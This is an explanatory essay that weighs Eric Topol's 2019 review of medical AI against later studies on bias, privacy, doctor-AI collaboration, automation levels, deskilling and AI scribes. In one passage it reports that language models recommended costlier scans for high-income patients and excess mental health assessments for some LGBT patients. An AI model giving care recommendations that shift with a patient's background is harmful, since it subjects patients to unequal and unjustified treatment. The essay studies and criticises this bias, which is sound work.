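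The evidence on access to chatbots is mixed. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 48% of upper-income adults use them for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults, which is the pattern Topol feared. But 35% of Black adults and 39% of Hispanic adults use them, compared with 29% of white adults. Greater use isn't necessarily an advantage. In the KFF poll, 32% of users with low incomes cited the cost of care as a major reason for turning to AI, so some may be using it because they can't get anything better.

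Topol's examples of unrepresentative data are skin images and genomes. Cross, Choma and Onofrey (2024), in *Bias in medical AI*, report that developers trained most melanoma models on images of mainly light-skinned patients from the United States, Europe and Australia, and that these models do worse on darker skin. Melanoma is rarer in people with dark skin, which partly explains the shortage of images. But doctors tend to find it later in these patients, who are less likely to survive it and so have a lot to gain from a tool that works. Alicia Martin and colleagues (2019) found that scores for predicting traits from DNA were about 4.5 times less accurate in people of African ancestry than in people of European ancestry, who made up most of the participants in the underlying studies.

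An overall accuracy figure can hide a gap in performance between patient groups. If a test detects 90% of cases in a group that makes up nine-tenths of the patients with a disease, and only 50% in the remaining tenth, its overall sensitivity is still 86%. Readers can see the gap only if developers report results for each group separately.

Records can also be less complete for poorer patients. Cross and colleagues give the example of an emergency department whose algorithm uses past diagnoses to decide who most needs a bed. Poorer patients more often receive care at several institutions, whose record systems may not be connected. If a patient's heart failure diagnosis is only in another hospital's system, the algorithm treats that patient as never having had heart failure.

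Topol's review doesn't mention a third source of bias, in which the data represent everyone but the developers have chosen the wrong thing to predict. The best-known example comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, published nine months later by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019). They studied a commercial program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program was meant to find the people with the greatest health needs, but it predicted how much each patient would cost.

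At the same level of illness, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients, partly because they had poorer access to care. The program used cost as a substitute for illness, which seems reasonable because sick people need more treatment, but it therefore gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients. Among patients whose scores were high enough for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Selecting by illness instead would have raised the Black share of this group from 18% to 47%.

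The program did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Adding more Black patients to the data would not have helped, because it would only have made the program's predictions of how little the system spent on them more precise. When the researchers had the program predict a combination of health and cost instead of cost alone, the bias fell by 84%.

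Topol acknowledges the argument that human bias is worse than algorithmic bias. The two are hard to separate in language models, which learn from what people have written. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025), Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's background. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients. For some groups of LGBT patients, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as was clinically justified.

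The experiment doesn't show whether doctors would have done worse, because the researchers didn't test doctors on the same 32 versions. That would be hard, since a doctor would soon see what the test was about. An advantage of algorithms is that researchers can measure their bias precisely and sometimes remove most of it, as Obermeyer's team did. But a hospital that assumes its software is fairer than its staff has little reason to run such a test.

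### Privacy and security

Topol regards privacy and security as an overriding issue for the future of medical AI. Breaches have become larger since 2019. In 2024, criminals broke into Change Healthcare, a company that processes American medical claims, and the breach affected about 190 million people. The attack had nothing to do with AI, but AI gives companies a reason to gather more data in one place, which makes a successful break-in worse. Topol concedes in his 2026 essay on the future of medicine that the record on privacy and security is not good.

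Removing names from the data offers limited protection. Topol warns that facial recognition or a genome could be used to identify people in large databases, and a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* soon supported the warning about facial recognition. Christopher Schwarz and colleagues (2019) reconstructed faces from the head MRI scans of 84 volunteers and used software to compare them with photographs, which matched 70 of the scans to the right person.

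The review's most alarming scenario is that someone could hack an algorithm to give people with diabetes too much insulin or make implanted defibrillators fire. In 2019 the FDA warned that an attacker could take control of certain insulin pumps, and American authorities issued a similar warning about a range of defibrillators. But an attacker had to be near the patient, so could not harm thousands of people at once, and the FDA knew of no patients harmed. The danger would grow if companies controlled many such devices over the internet. So far, cruder attacks have done more damage. In 2024, criminals disabled the computers of a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, and one of the hospitals later said that the long wait for a result had contributed to a patient's death.

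As a remedy, Topol proposes that people own their medical data and keep it on secure platforms, backed by legislation. He cites Estonia, where people can check online who has opened their health records. In 2026 he still thinks ownership could help. Patients could more easily take their records to a new doctor or refuse to let a company use them.

Data ownership would do less to prevent theft. In 2023, hackers used stolen passwords to enter about 14,000 accounts at the genetic testing company 23andMe. Through a feature that connects relatives, they obtained data about 6.9 million people, nearly all of whom had kept their passwords safe. A genome also reveals much about the owner's parents and children, who may not have agreed to share anything. Owners can also give their data away, for example by accepting terms that few people read.

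The review also predicts that people will have little interest in algorithms that risk exposing their medical history. In the KFF poll, 77% of American adults said they were concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools. Yet 41% of those who used AI for health had uploaded personal information such as test results or doctors' notes. These uploaders make up 13% of all adults, and 65% of them were concerned about privacy. So roughly one American adult in twelve has given medical information to an AI tool despite being concerned about its privacy, often to a company that the main American health privacy law doesn't cover. Privacy fears may still be keeping other people away, since figures on users leave out those who never started.

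## Doctors and machines working together

The "convergence of human and artificial intelligence" in the subtitle of Topol's review covers three claims. The first is that a doctor using AI will do better than either the doctor or the AI alone. The second is that medicine will probably never go beyond Level 3 on the scale for self-driving cars, at which the machine does the task and a human stands by. The third is that doctors can spend the time machines save on caring for patients. Each claim could be true even if the others are false. For instance, a machine might read X-rays better without a doctor's help and still leave the doctor more time to talk with patients.

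### Six pathologists and an algorithm

The review's best evidence that people and machines do better together is a study of breast cancer in lymph nodes. In *Impact of Deep Learning Assistance on the Histopathologic Review of Lymph Nodes* (2018), Steiner, MacDonald and colleagues had six pathologists read 70 digital slides twice, at least four weeks apart, once unaided and once with an algorithm that outlined suspicious areas in colour. The outlines helped most with tumour deposits of 2 millimetres or less. With the algorithm, the pathologists caught 91% of these instead of 83%, and took about half as long (61 seconds a slide instead of 116).

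The pathologists also corrected the algorithm. It outlined areas on 8 of the 24 cancer-free slides, but no pathologist using it called any of those slides cancerous. With its help, all six pathologists were more accurate than the algorithm alone, as one would expect from Topol's idea of convergence.

The study was done outside routine practice, although Topol describes it as a test in routine practice. The slides came from tissue that had been archived for at least ten years, and the pathologists read them in special sessions, without the extra slides and stains they could normally have asked for. None of them used digital slides in their ordinary work. The gain in detecting small deposits was measured on only 19 slides and amounts to about nine more correct readings out of 114. Every author worked for Google's parent company.

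The algorithm also marked at least one area on every slide with a sizeable tumour deposit, so the study couldn't show whether pathologists who trust the outlines would overlook a tumour the algorithm had missed. All six pathologists called one slide negative even though the algorithm had outlined part of a larger tumour on it.

### Why a second opinion may not help

In a much larger experiment, seeing an AI's estimates did not improve radiologists' average accuracy. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to assess stored chest X-rays with and without the AI's estimate of how likely each abnormality was. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and the radiologists' estimates moved closer to the AI's when they saw them.

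Giving the radiologists the patient's history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%. The researchers calculated that someone who perfectly combined the radiologist's and the AI's information would reach an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. The gain Topol expected was therefore possible but small, and most radiologists did not achieve it.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight and, more harmfully, treated it as independent of their own opinion, even though both came largely from the same X-ray.

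A radiologist who treats an AI's estimate as independent of their own can become more confident when they should become less so. Suppose that 20% of patients have a certain abnormality, which is odds of 1 to 4. After looking at an X-ray, a radiologist puts the chance at 80%, or 4 to 1, and the AI estimates 50%, or even odds. The AI's odds are four times the average, so a radiologist who treats its estimate as independent will multiply 4 to 1 by four and become 94% sure. But if the AI usually estimates 80% when an X-ray looks this suspicious to a radiologist, an estimate of only 50% should make the radiologist less sure.

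In the researchers' model, AI assistance can be harmful if a radiologist counts the same evidence twice, but not if the only mistake is giving the AI too little weight, because the radiologist still moves in the right direction, just not far enough. In the experiment, AI help improved accuracy when the AI gave an abnormality a very low probability, and reduced accuracy when the probability was intermediate. Because these effects cancelled out, the researchers conclude that a hospital should give most cases either to a radiologist or to the AI, and few to a radiologist with AI. Better training might change that conclusion. The study also used an algorithm from 2019 and judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five specialists, who can be wrong.

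Doctors have had similar trouble with language models. In a randomised trial (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*), doctors worked through six difficult cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those with conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested a newer OpenAI model, o1-preview, on five cases about what to do next for a patient. It scored 89%, while doctors using GPT-4 had scored 41% in an earlier study. The comparison is unfair because those doctors had the older model and nobody tested doctors using the newer one, but Topol counts this paper among those in which AI beat doctors with AI. In the earlier study, doctors using GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone, which scored 42%, and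 somewhat better than doctors without it, who scored 34%.

The same paper gives better evidence that AI can beat doctors working without it. The researchers compared the o1 model with two experienced doctors on 76 real cases from a Boston emergency department. The model and the doctors used only the written record, whereas a doctor at the bedside would also have seen how ill the patient looked. At the first assessment, when the least information was available, the model named the right diagnosis or something very close in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for the two doctors. By the time of admission, the model's lead over the better doctor had shrunk to three percentage points.

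At least one large trial in ordinary care has compared clinicians using AI with clinicians working without it. Topol cites this trial, which covered nearly 40,000 visits to clinics in Nairobi and found that an AI tool that checked clinicians' decisions reduced errors of diagnosis and treatment. This supports using AI to help clinicians, especially where specialists are scarce. The trial can't show that clinicians with AI do better than AI alone, since no patient in it relied on AI alone.

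### From combining to dividing the work

Topol changed his view as such results came in. In February 2025 he and Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard researcher who also worked on the radiology experiment, published an article in *The New York Times*. Guts and Growth's blog post *The Future of Medicine* (2025) excerpts their argument that the medical community may have been wrong to expect combining doctors with AI to be "the best of both worlds". They wrote that AI was outperforming doctors "even when they use it as a tool".

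That July they proposed an alternative in the journal *Radiology*, described in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). A hospital would divide the work between radiologists and AI instead of having them judge the same scan together. The AI might prepare the patient's history before the radiologist reads the scan, or write the report afterwards. Or the hospital might sort cases, leaving some entirely to AI, some to radiologists, and the rest to both.

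Dividing the work is still a kind of convergence, since both doctor and AI contribute to the patient's care, but it gives up the idea that a doctor improves every decision by taking part in it. The Swedish mammography trial had already tested a mild version, in which a radiologist still read every scan. Rajpurkar and Topol's example goes further, with an AI that clears normal scans and passes only the abnormal ones to a radiologist. They want hospitals to run pilot programmes first and publish the results. So far, the main argument for dividing the work is that having doctors and AI make decisions together has produced disappointing results, which is a good reason to try another approach but doesn't show that it works.

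### The Level 3 ceiling

An AI that clears scans by itself would also exceed the limit Topol set in 2019, which he took from a scale engineers use for self-driving cars. The medical equivalents below are approximate.

| Level | In a car | In medicine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver does everything | A doctor reads a scan unaided |
| 1 | The system steers or controls speed | Software marks suspicious spots |
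| 2 | The system does both while the driver watches | AI suggests a diagnosis and a doctor checks each one |
| 3 | The system drives in certain conditions and the driver takes over when asked | AI handles certain cases and calls a doctor when it needs one |
| 4 | The system drives in certain conditions with no driver on standby | AI handles certain cases without a doctor |
| 5 | The system drives anywhere | AI handles any patient |

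Topol argues that cars are unlikely to drive themselves in all conditions. If even cars need human backup, he reasons, health is too precious to leave to machines, except in routine matters with minimal risk. He concludes that humans must oversee how algorithms interpret images and data, so medicine will probably never pass Level 3.

The comparison with self-driving cars is weak support for Topol's claim that medicine is unlikely to go beyond Level 3 automation. Even if no car ever reaches Level 5, Level 4 remains possible, because it only requires a machine to work alone within set limits. Much of medicine consists of narrow, repeated tasks for which someone could set such limits. Topol's wording also leaves unclear whether doctors would check every AI diagnosis, which is Level 2, or could look away until the system alerts them to step in, which is Level 3.

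Medicine already had something close to Level 4 automation when the review appeared. Topol reports that the IDx eye-screening system works without a clinician. It handles one disease in one group of patients, and a specialist takes over only after a referral. Topol could put it under his exception for routine matters, but the system missed about one in eight cases in its trial, and the untreated disease can cause blindness, so the risk is hardly minimal. If the exception covers every narrow test that a doctor can follow up, it covers much of what developers want to automate, and his limit on automation no longer rules out much.

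The comparison with cars now also counts against the ceiling on autonomy. In 2026 Topol pointed out that the robotaxi company Waymo had reduced serious accidents by more than 90% compared with human drivers. Its taxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, which is Level 4. Topol stresses that Waymo needed more than 15 years of careful work to get there, and argues that medical AI should have to meet a similar standard of proof. That is a sensible reason to test autonomous systems carefully, but the comparison no longer suggests that they will never come. Proof will be harder to get in medicine, because a crash is obvious at once while a missed cancer may not come to light for years.

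Utah has begun to let AI prescribe under supervision that loosens in stages. The state first allowed an AI to renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a second pilot, in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after the AI has made them until the 500th patient. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample. The AI may choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

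The pilot therefore starts near Level 2 and ends near Level 4, within a task that fits Topol's exception. It would include too few patients to show that a more dangerous task is safe. If physicians found no serious errors in 500 patients, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 0.6%. That rate may be acceptable for acne cream, but not for insulin or blood thinners.

### When the backup is out of practice

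Level 3 depends on a human who can take over, but using the machine may make that human worse at the task. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had started using software to point out polyps. In colonoscopies done without the software, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before it arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after.

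The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had already learned how to look. But the study was observational, and something else may have changed. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and busier doctors may have searched less carefully. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill. The doctors may have got used to waiting for the software's signal, a habit that might disappear with practice.

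Even so, the result complicates Topol's ceiling on automation, which relies on doctors as backup. Doctors will get less practice as the machines improve, so they will be less prepared to take over when one fails. Hospitals could have doctors do some cases without the software, much as airlines have pilots practise flying by hand, but those patients would miss out on its benefits.

### The case for leaving the doctor out

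Ezekiel Emanuel, an oncologist and bioethicist, and Vinod Khosla, an investor whose firm backed OpenAI early, reject the ceiling altogether. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (Emanuel and Khosla, 2026) disputes the physician Robert Wachter's prediction that care from AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". They think AI alone is likely to become the better option for the thinking parts of medicine. epocrates, a medical reference service, lists these tasks as taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing by guideline and managing chronic disease.

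Their argument relies on a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. At least 20 were in medicine, according to Medical Economics. Combining the two improved results when people were better than the AI, but adding people made results worse when the AI was better.

Adding a competent doctor to an AI can make diagnoses less accurate. Suppose an AI is right in 92% of cases and a supervising doctor corrects half its mistakes, which fixes 4% of all cases. If the doctor also overrules the AI in more than about 4.3% of the cases it got right, the pair does worse than the AI alone. If the AI is right in 99% of cases and the doctor still corrects half its mistakes, the pair does worse when the doctor overrules more than about one correct answer in 200.

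But "worse" here means worse than the AI alone. The same analysis, by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, found that people with AI generally did better than people without it, so it gives a hospital choosing between doctors with AI and doctors without it no reason to refuse the AI. The accuracy score also counts all mistakes equally, so a doctor who catches a fatal error and causes several trivial ones may lower the score and still be worth having.

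The larger difficulty is that Emanuel and Khosla's argument requires the AI to be better at the whole task in practice. In most of these studies, the AI receives a case that somebody has already written up. In the British chatbot trial, people left out important symptoms when they had to describe the case themselves. Emanuel and Khosla could reply that an AI can learn to take a good history, and it may. For now, their argument is strongest for well-defined tasks with complete information, where the argument for a Level 3 ceiling is also weakest.

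Two simulations came closer to testing the whole of a doctor's work. In *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine* (June 2026), Topol reviewed MIRA, a system that questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests and chose treatment in 500 cases drawn from emergency departments. It reached the right diagnosis in 87.8% of cases, compared with 78.1% for four doctors. In the other simulation, Google's AMIE managed 100 patients, played by actors, over three visits each. Its plans were at least as good overall as those of 21 primary care doctors, and specialists rated its treatments precise in 95% of cases, compared with 67% for the doctors.

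Topol calls both systems a major step forward "within the constraints of a simulation". Everything took place in text, the data were tidy, and MIRA's cases covered only eight conditions. Both systems scored well on following guidelines closely, but he doubts that this is always good, since many guidelines rest on expert opinion and none accounts for what a particular patient fears or can afford.

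Topol wants a randomised trial to settle the matter, with three groups of patients: one treated by AI from start to finish, one by clinicians alone and one by both together. This is the right design, and by proposing it he concedes that the answer is open, which he did not do when he set a ceiling on automation in 2019. He expects no such trial soon, because it would be hard to fund and the models keep changing. If 2% of patients came to serious harm under ordinary care, the trial would need about 11,000 patients in each group to show a fall to 1.5%.

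### Where the saved time goes

Topol's review left open whether people would use the gains from AI to repair the relationship between doctor and patient. In *High Hopes for "Deep Medicine"?* (2020), the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Joshua Hatherley argue that the economics of health care make AI more likely to worsen that relationship than to repair it, because an employer that earns money from each visit has a reason to fill saved time with more visits.

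Topol acknowledges the danger and says that using the technology this way would be "destructive". He argues that clinicians must bargain together for longer appointments. This remedy depends on politics rather than software, and it assumes that doctors, like their patients, want longer appointments. Many do, but some are paid per visit and so may prefer shorter ones.

AI note-taking is the best test so far of whether AI saves doctors time, because that is its purpose. The software listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. Paul Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 doctors in Los Angeles to one of two such products or to neither. One product reduced the time doctors spent on each note by 9.5% compared with using neither, and the other made no clear difference. For a doctor who writes 20 notes a day at five minutes each,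 a 9.5% reduction would save less than ten minutes a day, or about half a minute per patient. A smaller randomised trial at the University of Wisconsin found less burnout among clinicians who used a note-taking system, so the tools may be worth having even if they save little time.

In a 2025 evaluation in London led by Great Ormond Street Hospital, clinicians using AI note-taking spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients, as Topol had hoped. In emergency departments they also saw 13.4% more patients per shift, as Sparrow and Hatherley would expect. The evaluation did not assign clinicians at random, so other changes may explain part of both increases.

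Seeing more patients can also be consistent with good care. Someone who has waited nine hours in an emergency department would probably have preferred a shorter wait to a longer conversation with the doctor. Sparrow and Hatherley's objection is strongest where there is no such queue and the extra visits mainly increase the employer's income.

Topol also assumed that empathy would remain the human contribution. He now admits he had not expected machines to help with it. In 13 of 15 studies he cites, patients found more empathy in text messages from chatbots than in those from clinicians. Clinicians often write these messages in a hurry between appointments, so the studies don't show how a chatbot would compare with a doctor who had time to sit down with the patient.
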